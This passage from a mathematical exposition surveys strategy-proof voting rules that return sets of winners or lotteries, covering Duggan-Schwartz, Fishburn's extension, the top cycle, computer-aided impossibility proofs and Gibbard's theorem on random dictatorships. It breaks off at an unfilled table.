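Alan Taylor proves the theorem in a 2002 article on voting systems in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, using top sets, a monotonicity condition for single winners, and groups of voters called dictating sets. The proof here has the same outline but takes its third step from Duggan and Schwartz.

Assume no optimist or pessimist can manipulate the rule. This assumption applies to every change of ballot in both directions, because either ballot might be the sincere one.

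1. **Single winners.** Suppose x wins alone and a voter changes her ballot without raising anyone above x. Then x still wins alone. To see this, suppose some other candidate y is now among the winners. If y was above x on the old ballot, an optimist with that ballot gains by the change. If y was below x, then y is still below x on the new ballot, and a pessimist with the new ballot gains by changing back.

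2. **Top sets.** Suppose every voter ranks all members of a set T above everyone else. Then all winners belong to T. To see this, pick a member x of T and move x to the top of each ballot, one voter at a time. If someone outside T was winning, someone outside T keeps winning, because a pessimist would gain by removing all such winners. But at the end everyone ranks x first, and x must win alone. By assumption x wins alone in some profile, and by step 1 we can turn that profile into this one without changing the winner.

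3. **A collective preference.** Write x ≻ y if x wins alone after we move x and y to the top of every ballot, keeping their order. By step 1, this depends only on which voters prefer x to y, and extra support for x cannot hurt. By step 2, x ≻ y whenever all voters prefer x to y. The relation is also transitive. Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z, and move all three candidates to the top of every ballot.

If y were among the winners, we could move z to third place on one ballot after another, and y would keep winning. A voter who prefers y to x has y first on the new ballot, so if the change made y stop winning, an optimist with the new ballot would switch back to the old one. A voter who prefers x to y and whose ballot changes had y last of the three on the old ballot, so if the change made y stop winning, a pessimist with the old ballot would gain by making it. Once z is third on every ballot, only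 x and y are at the top and y still wins, which contradicts x ≻ y.

So y loses, and z loses for the same reason. By step 2, x wins alone. By step 1, moving y to third place keeps x the sole winner, so x ≻ z.

4. **Dictating sets.** The proof of the Barberà-Kelly theorem used only these properties of ≻, so its argument about decisive groups applies here. A group that gets its way against everyone else on one pair is decisive on all pairs. Any two decisive groups have members in common, and those members form a decisive group too.

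5. **Voters who are not nominators.** Suppose voter i ranks x first in some profile, but x loses. Let the other voters move x to last place and some candidate y to first place. Then x still loses, because a pessimist with x in last place would otherwise change back. If i moves y to second place, x still loses, because an optimist would otherwise have gained. If i now moved y to first place, y would win alone by step 2. So y must already be the sole winner, since otherwise some winner is below y on i's ballot and a pessimist would make this move. The others can now raise x to second place, and by step 1, y still wins alone. So y ≻ x although i prefers x, which means that all the voters except i form a decisive group.

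If there were no nominator, step 5 would give, for each voter, a group that leaves her out. By step 4, at least one voter would belong to all of these groups. This is a contradiction, because each voter is left out of at least one of them.

### What anonymity adds

If the rule treats all voters alike and one voter is a nominator, then every voter is a nominator, so the winners must include every candidate whom anyone ranks first. The omninomination rule returns these candidates and no others, so it is the most selective rule that meets the conditions.

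The omninomination rule does meet them. An optimist cannot gain by lying because her favourite is already among the winners. A pessimist cannot gain either, because lying can only remove her favourite from the winners or add a candidate she likes less.

The Pareto rule is another such rule. It also lets every voter's first choice win, so optimists have nothing to gain. If a voter's lie removes her worst winner w, some new winner must be preferred to w on every ballot, including her false one. She truly ranks this new winner below w, because otherwise w would have lost anyway, so a pessimist does not gain either. The omninomination rule becomes the only such rule if we also require every winner to be someone's first choice. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* uses this condition under the name top-selection.

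This is close to an impossibility result for practical elections, because any anonymous rule that meets the conditions produces a tie if even one voter's first choice differs from everyone else's.

### Fishburn's extension and the top cycle

Fishburn's extension is less demanding, and several Condorcet extensions are strategy-proof under it. Brandt and Lederer list the omninomination rule, the Pareto rule, the Condorcet rule and the top cycle as strategy-proof, along with the rule that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Pareto rule's winners otherwise. Almost no other well-known rule is strategy-proof under this extension.

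The top cycle even passes under Gärdenfors's extension. Call a set dominant if each member beats every outsider by majority, so that the top cycle is the smallest dominant set. Suppose a lie changes the top cycle from Y to X and the voter gains. She cannot add to a candidate's support against a rival she already ranks lower, which rules out all three possible cases:

- **Neither set contains the other.** Before the lie, the candidates only in Y beat those only in X. After it, the reverse is true. But she already ranks those only in X higher, so she cannot have caused this.
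- **X contains Y.** She ranks the added candidates above everyone in Y. Since Y beat them before and the lie cannot have helped them, Y still beats them. Y also beats everyone outside X, so Y is a smaller dominant set than X.
- **Y contains X.** She ranks X above the candidates who dropped out. X beats them after the lie, so it also beat them before, when she gave X her full support. X then also beat everyone outside Y, so X was a smaller dominant set than Y.

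The uncovered set fails with five candidates. Take the ballots bcead, cdeab and adbce:

| Candidate | Beats if the first voter is sincere | Beats if she casts bcaed |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, d | b, d, e |
| b | c, e | c, e |
| c | a, d, e | a, d, e |
| d | b, e | b, e |
| e | a | nobody |

If the first voter votes sincerely, the uncovered set is {a, b, c, d}. If she swaps e and a, then a beats e. Now a beats d and everyone whom d beats, so a covers d, her last choice, and the uncovered set shrinks to {a, b, c}. This is a gain under Fishburn's extension and for a pessimist, but weak dominance does not rank the two sets.

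### An impossibility proof by computer

Other rules that never elect a Pareto-dominated candidate have the same problem if they rely only on majority comparisons. Brandt and Geist proved this with the help of a computer. Suppose ballots are strict, there are at least five candidates, and the number of voters is odd and at least seven. Then no rule has all of these properties:

- It depends only on which candidate wins each majority comparison.
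- It treats all candidates alike.
- It never elects a candidate if all voters prefer some other candidate.
- It is strategy-proof under Fishburn's extension.

Brandt and Geist show that the computer can work with majority comparisons instead of profiles of ballots. It is enough to check whether a voter could gain by reversing some of these comparisons, where she must sincerely support each one she reverses. With five candidates there are 1,024 possible patterns of comparisons, and only 12 if we ignore the candidates' names.

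The next step is to translate the question into propositional logic. For every pattern and every set of candidates, a variable represents whether the rule returns that set for that pattern. Clauses require exactly one set for each pattern, exclude Pareto-dominated winners, and forbid any pair of outcomes that would let some voter benefit by lying. A SAT solver, a program that searches for variable values that make all the clauses true at once, finds that none exist.

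Brandt and Geist extended the result to more candidates with an argument they worked out by hand. To obtain a proof that people can check, they extracted a small group of clauses that contradict each other. In one step, a voter with the ballot ecadb changes the set of winners from {a, b, c, d} to {a, c, d, e}. Her favourite replaces her last choice, so this is a gain under Fishburn's extension, but weak dominance does not rank the two sets. The impossibility does not hold under weak dominance, because the uncovered set is strategy-proof there and has all the other properties.

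Researchers still use SAT solving for such proofs. Eberl and Lederer used it in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* to prove a similar theorem about procedures that combine voters' rankings into a collective ranking.

### The top cycle as the only remaining rule

Brandt and Lederer later identified the rules that remain, and they did so for the larger class of rules that may also use the size of the majorities. Ballots are strict, and the rule has to work for any number of voters. The top cycle is the only rule with these four properties:

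- It depends only on the majority margins.
- The outcome stays the same if we replace every voter with the same number of identical copies.
- Every nonempty set of candidates is the winning set in some profile.
- It is strategy-proof under Fishburn's extension.

The third condition excludes rules such as the Condorcet rule, which never returns a set of intermediate size. In a related theorem, Brandt and Lederer replace it with two milder requirements, that the rule treat candidates alike and that every candidate be the sole winner in some profile. The strategy-proof rules are then those that always return a dominant set and are robust, meaning that if the winning set in one profile is also dominant in another, no candidate outside it wins in the second. The top cycle, the Condorcet rule and the rule that returns everyone except the Condorcet loser all qualify. None of these three rules uses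 the size of the majorities, although the theorem allows rules that do.

The rule must work for any number of voters because, if the number is fixed, one can tell from the margins when voters are unanimous. With exactly 100 voters, for example, a margin of 100 means that everyone prefers one candidate to the other. The Pareto rule can then be computed from the margins, and it meets all the conditions.

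This is a much better result than the Duggan-Schwartz theorem allows, because the top cycle has no nominators when there are three or more voters. However, the top cycle sometimes elects Pareto-dominated candidates. Brandt and Lederer consider this tolerable because most real elections seem to have a Condorcet winner. Removing the Pareto-dominated candidates and then computing the top cycle of the rest also gives a strategy-proof rule, but this rule does not depend only on majority margins. If the two steps are reversed, the rule is no longer strategy-proof.

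### Fishburn's extension when ballots contain ties

When voters may rank candidates as tied, strategy-proofness under Fishburn's extension excludes far more voting rules. To prefer one set to another, a voter now needs to rank candidates only "at least as high" in each comparison, with at least one strict preference involving a candidate who is not in both sets. In *Voting with Ties*, Brandt and colleagues prove that no anonymous, Pareto-optimal rule is strategy-proof in this sense if there are at least three candidates and three voters.

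With three candidates and three voters, there are 455 profiles if we ignore the order of the voters, and the proof has to exclude about 3.3 × 10³⁸⁴ anonymous rules. The proof from the SAT solver uses 21 of these profiles and applies strategy-proofness 89 times. Brandt and colleagues also showed that no proof of this form can use fewer than 19 profiles, and checked their proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step.

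If the rule must also treat candidates alike, the result already holds for two voters, and three profiles are enough to prove it:

1. **abc and bac.** If we exchange the names a and b, we get the same two ballots in the other order. So either both a and b win or neither does. Since b Pareto-dominates c, the winners are {a, b}.
2. **abc and (bc)a.** Again b Pareto-dominates c, so c loses. If a won alone, the second voter would gain by casting bac, which leads to {a, b}. If b won alone, a voter with the sincere ballot bac in the first profile would gain by casting (bc)a. So the winners are {a, b}.
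3. **a(bc) and (bc)a.** Exchanging b and c does not change these ballots, so either both win or neither does. If both won, the first voter would gain by casting abc, which leads to {a, b}. So a wins alone. But then the first voter in the second profile would gain by casting a(bc), which is a contradiction.

Only the third profile in the proof requires a comparison that weak dominance doesn't make. A voter with the ballot a(bc) prefers {a, b} to {a, b, c} under Fishburn's extension but not under weak dominance. The Pareto rule returns {a, b, c} in the third profile, and it is strategy-proof under weak dominance even when ballots contain ties.

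Weak dominance is already enough for an impossibility result about Pareto-optimal rules that depend only on majority margins. If a rule may use only the results of the majority comparisons and not their size, we can weaken Pareto optimality and still get an impossibility. Brandt and colleagues show in their paper on indecisiveness that, with at least three candidates and three voters, no such rule can both be strategy-proof and let every candidate win alone in some profile.

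### Theorems that leave only dictators

Two well-known theorems reach conclusions as harsh as that of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, but they assume much more about what counts as a gain.

Zhou and Ching combine Fishburn's extension with a strong definition of strategy-proofness, which a rule violates even if a voter's lie only leads to a set that the extension doesn't rank against the honest outcome. Only dictatorial and constant rules satisfy this definition.

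The top cycle narrowly fails this test. Brandt and Lederer define a somewhat richer comparison that treats some of the unranked pairs as equally good. For example, a voter with the ballot bdeca could change the winning set from {c} to {a, b, c, d} by lying, and the richer comparison treats these two sets as equally good for that voter. Under this comparison, the top cycle satisfies even the strong definition. Zhou and Ching's result therefore depends heavily on how we treat the pairs that Fishburn's extension leaves unranked.

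In *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences* (2001), Salvador Barberà, Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen instead let voters report complete rankings of sets. Each voter has her own view of how likely the candidates are to win a tie-break and ranks the sets by expected utility. If all such rankings are possible and a set wins whenever every voter ranks it first, only dictatorial rules are strategy-proof. If voters must consider tied candidates equally likely to win, the rules that return the favourites of two fixed voters are also strategy-proof.

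Under these assumptions, even the omninomination rule is not strategy-proof. Suppose one voter's sincere ballot is abc and the other voter ranks c first. If the first voter thinks that a would almost certainly lose a tie-break against c but that b would almost certainly win one, she prefers {b, c} to {a, c} and gains by ranking b first. This is not a gain under any of the orderings in the earlier table.

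### How gaps in an ordering make room for more outcomes

Leaving a pair of sets unranked can allow a rule to choose an outcome that a complete ordering would exclude. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* studies this effect when an unpopular facility, such as a landfill, must be placed on a line of possible sites. Each voter has a least preferred site and, on either side of it, prefers sites that are further away, so her favourite is always at one end of the line.

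Suppose there are four sites, numbered 1 to 4, and the facility takes up two neighbouring ones. The possible outcomes are Left = {1, 2}, Middle = {2, 3} and Right = {3, 4}. A responsive extension is a complete ranking of the outcomes that respects the voter's preference whenever two outcomes differ in only one site. Responsive dominance ranks one outcome above another only if all responsive extensions do. Left and Middle differ only in sites 1 and 3, and Middle and Right only in sites 2 and 4, so there are three types of voter:

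| Type | Prefers | Ranking of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Left voter | 1 to 3 and 2 to 4 | Left, Middle, Right |
| Right voter | 3 to 1 and 4 to 2 | Right, Middle, Left |
| Outer voter | 1 to 3 and 4 to 2 | Middle is worst, Left and Right are unranked |

The paper gives a profile with one left voter and one right voter in which neither can gain by lying if the rule picks Middle, provided that the rule responds suitably to other ballots. We can complete the example with a full rule for two voters:

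- If one is a left voter and the other a right voter, choose Middle.
- If there is a left voter but no right voter, choose Left. If there is a right voter but no left voter, choose Right.
- If both are outer voters, choose Right if both have site 4 as their favourite, and Left otherwise.

Against a right voter, a left voter can obtain only Middle or Right, and she prefers Middle. The same holds in reverse for a right voter against a left voter. In all other cases, left and right voters get their favourite outcome. A sincere outer voter never gets Middle, and she cannot gain by changing the outcome from Left to Right or vice versa, because responsive dominance does not rank them. The rule is therefore strategy-proof.

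Suppose voters compare outcomes first by their best site, which makes the ordering complete. When there are two outer voters, one whose favourite is site 1 and one whose favourite is site 4, the rule chooses Left. But the second voter now prefers Right and can obtain it by voting like a right voter.

*Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* proves that, under this complete ordering, if a strategy-proof rule picks Left whenever everyone's favourite is site 1 and Right whenever everyone's favourite is site 4, it never chooses Middle. If the rule also treats voters alike, it must choose Right when at least a fixed number of voters have site 4 as their favourite, and Left otherwise.

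## How does weak dominance compare with treating a tie as a lottery?

If voters know that an even-chance lottery breaks every tie, each voter can compare any two sets of winners by the average utility of their members. This settles many comparisons that weak dominance leaves open, so some rules that are strategy-proof under weak dominance give voters a reason to lie under the lottery.

Taylor has a simple example with three voters, whose ballots are abc, abc and cab. Suppose the first voter's utilities for a, b and c are 1, 0.9 and 0, and she considers casting bac:

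| First voter's ballot | Winners under the omninomination and Pareto rules | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| abc (sincere) | {a, c} | 0.5 |
| bac | {a, b, c} | about 0.63 |

With sincere ballots, nobody ranks b first and everyone prefers a to b, so both rules exclude b. The voter's lie adds b to the tie, which raises her average utility whenever her utility for b is above 0.5, the average for a and c. Weak dominance does not rank the two sets, because both contain her first and last choices.

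Under the omninomination rule, only a lie of this form can help a voter. Someone else must rank her favourite first, or her favourite drops out of the set of winners, and nobody else may rank the added candidate first. In a large electorate almost every candidate is somebody's first choice, so voters will rarely have this opportunity.

Ballots are strict in what follows, except where ties are mentioned.

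### First-order stochastic dominance

We usually know a voter's ranking but not her utilities, so the standard way to compare lotteries is first-order stochastic dominance. Lottery p dominates lottery q for a voter if, for every candidate x, p gives her at least as high a chance as q of getting x or someone she likes better, and a strictly higher chance for at least one x.

This is equivalent to p having a higher expected utility than q for every utility function that fits her ballot. For the ballot abc, let P₁ be the chance that a wins and P₂ the chance that a or b wins. Her expected utility is

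u(c) + (u(a) − u(b))P₁ + (u(b) − u(c))P₂.

Both differences are positive, so expected utility rises if one of the two chances rises and neither falls. If either chance falls, we can choose utilities that make the difference multiplying it so large that expected utility falls too. The same argument works for more candidates.

| Even-chance lottery on | Chance of a | Chance of a or b |
|---|---|---|
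| {a, c} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {b, c} | 0 | 1/2 |
| {a, b, c} | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The lottery on {a, c} dominates the lottery on {b, c}, although weak dominance does not rank these sets. Neither method ranks Taylor's pair, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. Adding b to {a, c} lowers the chance of a but raises the chance of a or b, so whether the voter gains depends on how much she likes b.

With four candidates, stochastic dominance between even-chance lotteries ranks 78 of the 105 pairs of sets, compared with 45 for weak dominance and 58 for Fishburn's extension. It includes all of Fishburn's comparisons, because those hold for every choice of fixed weights in the tie-break, including equal weights. Stochastic dominance and Gärdenfors's extension each rank some pairs that the other does not. For the ballot abcd, only stochastic dominance ranks {a, c} above {b, d}. Only Gärdenfors's extension ranks {a, d} above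 {b, c, d}; stochastic dominance does not, because an even draw gives the voter her last choice half the time from {a, d} but a third of the time from {b, c, d}.

### How much does each test assume?

We can order the tests by the assumptions under which a lie has to raise the voter's expected utility. Each test in this table counts every manipulation that the tests above it count:

| Test | Tie-breaking lottery | Utility functions that fit her ballot | Does Taylor's lie count? |
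|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dominance | Every lottery that gives each tied candidate a chance | All | No |
| Fishburn's extension | Every lottery with fixed weights for the candidates | All | No |
| Even chances, sure gain | Even chances | All | No |
| Even chances, restricted utilities | Even chances | At least one from a chosen set | Depends on the set |
| Even chances, possible gain | Even chances | At least one | Yes |

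The first row restates that weak dominance is equivalent to a gain for all lotteries and all utilities. In the fourth row, the chosen set must contain at least one function that fits her ballot.

The Duggan-Schwartz theorem concerns gains for optimists and pessimists, all of which are possible gains in the sense of the last row. Taylor's lie benefits neither an optimist nor a pessimist, because the best and worst winners stay the same. This is why the omninomination rule satisfies the theorem's conditions but still fails the last test.

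The last three rows also apply to lottery rules, which return a lottery with unequal chances. A lie is a sure gain if it raises expected utility for every utility function that fits the voter's ballot, and a possible gain if it does so for at least one. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, call a rule weakly strategy-proof if it allows no sure gains, and strongly strategy-proof if it allows no possible gains.

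### Gibbard's theorem on lottery rules

After proving the impossibility theorem for resolute rules, Allan Gibbard asked whether rules that use chance could avoid the impossibility. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), he used the strong definition and found that only a narrow class of rules satisfies it.

A lottery rule is strongly strategy-proof exactly when swapping two neighbouring candidates on a voter's ballot changes only those two candidates' chances of winning, and never lowers the chance of the one who moves up.

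Suppose a voter changes her ballot by moving y from just below x to just above x. The old and new ballots have the same top groups, except for the one that ends between x and y. If the total chance of a shared group changed, a voter whose sincere ballot is one of the two could raise it by casting the other. So only the chances of x and y can change, and y's chance cannot fall, or a voter who sincerely ranks y above x would gain by reversing the swap. Conversely, suppose every such swap can only shift probability from x to y. We can reach any false ballot from the sincere one by swaps that each move a candidate above someone the voter truly prefers. Each swap can only shift probability from a candidate she likes better to one she likes less, so she never gains.

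The omninomination rule with an even draw violates this condition in Taylor's example. When the voter swaps a and b, the chance of c also changes, from 1/2 to 1/3.

A lottery rule is unilateral if only one voter can affect the outcome, and duple if only two fixed candidates can ever win. By Gibbard's theorem, every strongly strategy-proof lottery rule is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, meaning that it picks one of these rules at random, with fixed probabilities, and applies it.

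The best-known consequence is that the rule must be a random dictatorship, which picks a voter according to fixed probabilities that do not depend on the ballots and elects her first choice. This result needs three more conditions: there are at least three candidates, the rule is defined for every profile of strict ballots, and it is unanimous, meaning that a candidate whom everyone ranks first wins for certain.

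This follows from the description of mixtures. If a mixture is unanimous, so is every rule in it with positive probability. A duple rule cannot be unanimous with three or more candidates, because it can elect only two of them. A unanimous unilateral rule elects its one voter's first choice when everyone agrees with her, and since the other ballots have no effect, it always elects her first choice.

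If the rule must also treat all voters alike, each voter has the same chance of being the dictator. A candidate's chance of winning is then the share of voters who rank that candidate first. In the nine-voter example, a wins with probability 4/9, b with 3/9 and c with 2/9, although c is the Condorcet winner. In Taylor's example, the first voter's lie would only move a third of the probability from a to b, leaving her worse off.

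The omninomination rule returns exactly the candidates who have some chance of winning under this random dictatorship. The random dictatorship is strongly strategy-proof because each candidate's chance is proportional to the number of voters who rank them first, instead of equal for all these candidates. Its weakness is that a candidate whom 999 of 1,000 voters rank first still loses with probability 1/1,000.

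*The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barberà, 1977) shows that a unanimous rule is either dictatorial or "uniformly manipulable" if it does not leave "too much" to chance, in a sense the paper makes precise.

### With even chances, at most two voters matter

If a random dictatorship may use only even-chance lotteries, it can choose the dictator from at most two voters. Suppose voter i ranks a first and everyone else ranks b first. Then a wins with the probability pᵢ that voter i is the dictator, and b wins with probability 1 − pᵢ. The two have equal chances, or one is certain to win, only if pᵢ is 0, 1/2 or 1. This holds for every voter, and the probabilities sum to 1, so either one voter always decides or two fixed voters each decide half the time.

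Allan Feldman proved in 1980, as Brandt and Lederer state the result, that every even-chance rule that is strongly strategy-proof and never elects a Pareto-dominated candidate is dictatorial or bidictatorial. A bidictatorial rule draws the winner from the first choices of two fixed voters. Feldman called such a rule a duumvirate, according to Karmokar and colleagues. The theorem of Barberà, Dutta and Sen for equally likely winners allows the same two kinds of rule.

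With three or more voters, no such rule treats everyone alike, whereas weak dominance allows the omninomination rule, the Pareto rule and several Condorcet extensions. Much of this difference comes from counting possible gains instead of sure ones, not from the even-chance lottery itself.

### What theorems about winning sets imply for lotteries

Brandt and colleagues point out that the conditions in their theorems about indecisiveness and the impossibility results both carry over to lottery rules. The connection is through the set of candidates to whom a lottery rule gives a positive chance of winning.

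If a voter's lie changes a lottery's set of possible winners to one that weakly dominates it, the voter is sure to gain, whatever the probabilities are. So if a lottery rule allows no sure gains, the rule that returns its set of possible winners is strategy-proof under weak dominance, and every impossibility theorem about such rules also restricts the lottery rule.

The three theorems on indecisiveness therefore apply to weakly strategy-proof lottery rules when ballots may contain ties, with the same minimum numbers of voters and candidates. For example, if such a rule is support-based and gives Pareto-dominated candidates no chance, at least one of each voter's favourites always has a positive chance of winning. If each candidate is certain to win in some profile under such a rule, a Condorcet loser sometimes has a positive chance.

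These consequences are less serious for lotteries than for sets. If a single voter can force a widely disliked candidate into a three-way tie, an even draw elects that candidate a third of the time, whereas a lottery rule can give the same candidate a one-in-a-million chance.

Positive results do not carry over in this way. The uncovered set is strategy-proof under weak dominance, but not when ties are settled by an even draw. In the earlier example with the ballots bcead, cdeab and adbce, the first voter can remove her last choice, d, from a four-way tie. This raises the chances of a, b and c from 1/4 to 1/3 each, so she gains whatever her utilities are.

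### Lottery rules that allow no sure gains

Weak strategy-proofness leaves far more room than Gibbard's definition. Brandt and Lederer describe a large class of rules that satisfy it for strict ballots. These rules give each candidate a score of at least zero and elect candidates with probabilities proportional to their scores. When a voter swaps two neighbouring candidates:

- only the scores of these two candidates can change;
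- the score of the candidate who moves up cannot fall;
- if that candidate's score stays the same, so does the other one's.

At most one candidate may have an infinite score, and that candidate then wins for certain. This covers the Condorcet rule with an even draw, where a Condorcet winner has an infinite score and, if there is no Condorcet winner, every candidate has a score of 1. The last condition has some exceptions for infinite scores.

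Every rule in the class is weakly strategy-proof. When all scores are positive and finite, the proof considers three cases in which a voter's lie changes the lottery. If the sum of all scores rises, her favourite's chance falls, because lying cannot raise her favourite's score. If the sum falls, her last choice's chance rises, because lying cannot lower that candidate's score. If the sum stays the same, Brandt and Lederer show that, among the candidates whose scores change, the one she sincerely ranks highest must lose score, so she has a lower chance of getting that candidate or someone better. In each case, the lie lowers her expected utility under some utility function that fits her sincere ballot.

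The class includes rules that are almost deterministic. If the scores are the numbers of first places, we get the uniform random dictatorship. Raising these numbers to a high power brings the rule as close to plurality as we like. In the nine-voter example, a's chance is 4/9 with the plain numbers, 16/29 with their squares and about 95% with their tenth powers.

But plurality is easy to manipulate, and raising the power does not remove the incentive to lie. Suppose again that there are four voters, one with the ballot abc and three whose first choices are b, c and c. With tenth powers, the scores are 1 for a, 1 for b and 1,024 for c. If the first voter votes for b instead, b and c each win with probability 1/2. She gives up a 1 in 1,026 chance of electing a, so this is not a sure gain. But if her utility for c is 0, lying raises her expected utility as long as a is worth less than 512 times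 as much to her as b, so few voters would be deterred.

Brandt and Lederer also study even-chance rules that use only first choices. A rule that uses only first choices is weakly strategy-proof exactly when a voter who changes the lottery by naming a different favourite always lowers her old favourite's chance. The omninomination rule meets this condition, because such a change either removes her old favourite from the draw or adds another candidate to it.

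A more decisive variant does too. It elects a candidate if more than half of the voters rank them first, and otherwise gives an equal chance to every candidate whom at least one voter ranks first. Among the even-chance rules that use only first choices, treat all voters equally and all candidates equally, and allow no sure gains, this one relies least on chance.

Condorcet extensions do worse when a tie is treated as a lottery. With at least five candidates and an odd number of voters, also at least five, no weakly strategy-proof even-chance rule both elects every Condorcet winner for certain and gives Pareto-dominated candidates no chance. Under weak dominance, the uncovered set, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are strategy-proof and meet both conditions. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that allowing uneven lotteries does not make this possible, but for any ε > 0, some weakly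 strategy-proof rule elects every Condorcet winner for certain and gives Pareto-dominated candidates a total chance of at most ε.

#### When ballots contain ties

The difference from weak dominance is much larger if voters may rank candidates as tied. Brandt and Lederer prove that, with at least three candidates and three voters, any even-chance rule that allows no sure gains and never elects a Pareto-dominated candidate always draws the winner from the favourites of at most two fixed voters. Feldman reached the same conclusion, but from a much stronger definition of strategy-proofness.

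The Pareto rule is therefore not strategy-proof when a fair draw breaks its ties, although it is under weak dominance. With the ballots a(bc) and (bc)a, the first voter can change the winners from {a, b, c} to {a, b} by casting abc. This raises the chance of a, her only favourite, from 1/3 to 1/2, and she does not mind losing c because she ranks it equal to b.

Uneven lotteries can avoid this problem. Random serial dictatorship, for example, puts the voters in a random order. The first voter narrows the field to her favourites, the next narrows it to her favourites among those, and so on. This rule is weakly strategy-proof and never elects a Pareto-dominated candidate.

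However, it can return a lottery even when another available lottery would be better for some voters and worse for none. A rule that never does this is called ex ante efficient. Brandl and colleagues proved in 2018 that, with at least four voters and four candidates, no weakly strategy-proof rule is ex ante efficient and treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. Their computer-generated proof used 47 profiles, and Brandt and Lederer later found a proof that uses 13. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) had already shown that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even if strategy-proofness is defined much more weakly than Gibbard defined it.

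### When only some utility functions count

We can also choose which utility functions to consider, instead of demanding a gain for all of them or for just one. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, fixes a set U of utility functions and counts a lie as a manipulation if it raises expected utility for some function in U that fits the voter's ballot. If U contains all utility functions, this is Gibbard's definition.

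Treating a tie as a lottery shows which voters have a reason to lie. Under the majority variant of the omninomination rule, with ballots abc, abc, cab and cab, no alternative has a majority of first places, so the lottery is between a and c. If the first voter casts bac instead, b joins the lottery. As in Taylor's example, she gains if b is worth more to her than the average of a and c.

Write uₖ for a voter's utility for the candidate in place k on her ballot. Lederer shows that this rule is safe for every voter with

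u₁ − u₂ ≥ (u₂ − u₃) + (u₂ − u₄) + … + (u₂ − uₘ).

This inequality means that her second choice is worth no more to her than the average of all the candidates. If there are at least as many voters as candidates, any voter whose utility function violates the inequality can sometimes gain by lying. For example, utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 violate it because the second choice is worth 2 and the average is 1.5.

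Another rule elects a candidate if all but at most k voters rank them first, and otherwise uses the uniform random dictatorship. It is strategy-proof exactly for voters with u₁ − u₂ ≥ k(u₂ − uₘ). With 100 voters and k = 10, a candidate with 90 first places wins for certain, but the rule is strategy-proof only if each voter prefers her first choice to her second at least ten times as strongly as her second to her last.

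#### Why Condorcet winners cause trouble

For Condorcet extensions, restricting the utilities hardly helps. Suppose there are three candidates, all voters have the same utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃ for their first, second and third choices, and the ballots are abc, bca and cab. Each voter can make her second choice the Condorcet winner by swapping her top two candidates, so the lottery must give each voter an expected utility of at least u₂ to prevent this manipulation. But each candidate is one voter's first choice, another's second and the third's last, so the voters' expected utilities add up to u₁ + u₂ + u₃ under any lottery. Strategy-proofness therefore requires u₁ + u₃ ≥ 2u₂.

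Voters whose sincere ballots would elect their second choice can also gain by forcing the same lottery. If a voter's true ballot is acb and the others cast bca and cab, then c is the Condorcet winner, but she gets the lottery by casting abc. Similarly, a voter whose true ballot is bac can get it by casting bca when the others cast abc and cab, and one whose true ballot is cba can get it by casting cab when the others cast abc and bca. Each of them gains unless u₁ + u₃ ≤ 2u₂.

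Both conditions hold only if the utilities are evenly spaced. In that case, the Condorcet rule with an even draw is strategy-proof, and Lederer shows that it is the only strategy-proof Condorcet extension when the number of voters is odd.

With four or more candidates, similar profiles lead to the conditions u₁ + uₘ ≥ 2u₂ and u₁ + uₘ ≤ 2uₘ₋₁. These contradict each other, because a voter prefers her second choice to her second-last. So whatever utilities we choose for the places on a ballot, some voter can gain under every Condorcet extension. Lederer proves this for five or more voters, except six and eight. The result holds even if we know every voter's utilities exactly, as long as they depend only on the candidates' places on her ballot.

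#### Voters with two near-favourites

The last of Lederer's theorems concerns voters who are almost indifferent between their top two candidates. Suppose there are at least three candidates and three voters, and u₁ − u₂ ≤ (ε/2)(u₂ − u₃) for some ε > 0. If a rule is strategy-proof for these utilities and gives Pareto-dominated candidates no chance, it cannot guarantee a chance of s + ε or more to every candidate with a share s of the first places, for any s strictly between 0 and 1, whereas the uniform random dictatorship guarantees them a chance of s.

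With the utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 from Taylor's example, the smallest possible ε is 2/9. So no such rule can guarantee a 93% chance of winning to every candidate whom 70% of the voters rank first. As voters get closer to being indifferent between their top two candidates, the limit approaches 70%.

### Lotteries over sets of winners

The rules discussed so far return either a set of winners or a lottery over candidates. Karmokar and colleagues combine the two in rules that draw a set of winners by lottery. A later step picks one member of that set.

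As in the model of Barberà, Dutta and Sen, each voter gives every candidate a positive weight that reflects her own view of the tie-break. She values a set by its conditional expected utility, which is the weighted average of its members' utilities. In Taylor's example, with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0, equal weights give {a, c} a value of 0.5 and {a, b, c} about 0.63. But if her weights for a, b and c are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the values are about 0.947 and 0.945. The lie then hurts her slightly, because she already expects a to win the tie-break.

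Voters report complete rankings of sets based on these values. A lie counts as a gain if, for some set X, it raises the chance of an outcome that the voter likes at least as much as X. This is Gibbard's demanding definition, applied to sets instead of candidates.

For at least three candidates, the main theorems describe all rules that are strategy-proof in this sense and unanimous:

| Voters' weights | Voters and candidates | Possible rules |
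|---|---|---|
| Any positive weights | At least 2 voters | Random dictatorships |
| Equal weights | At most 3 voters, or at least 4 candidates | Random bidictatorships |
| Equal weights | At least 4 voters and exactly 3 candidates | Coalition-weighted rules |

A random bidictatorship picks one or two voters according to fixed probabilities and returns the set of their first choices. If voters may have any positive weights, the rule can never return a tie.

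A coalition-weighted rule gives each group of voters a number v, which is the probability that a candidate wins alone if exactly that group ranks them first. The rest of the probability goes to pairs. The chance of {x, y} is the number for the supporters of x and y together, minus the numbers for the two separate groups. This class includes the random bidictatorships but is larger. Karmokar and colleagues give an example with four voters, where v is 0.09 for one voter, 0.27 for two, 0.59 for three and 1 for all four. If two voters rank a first, one ranks b first and one ranks c first, the chances are:

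| {a} | {b} | {c} | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} |
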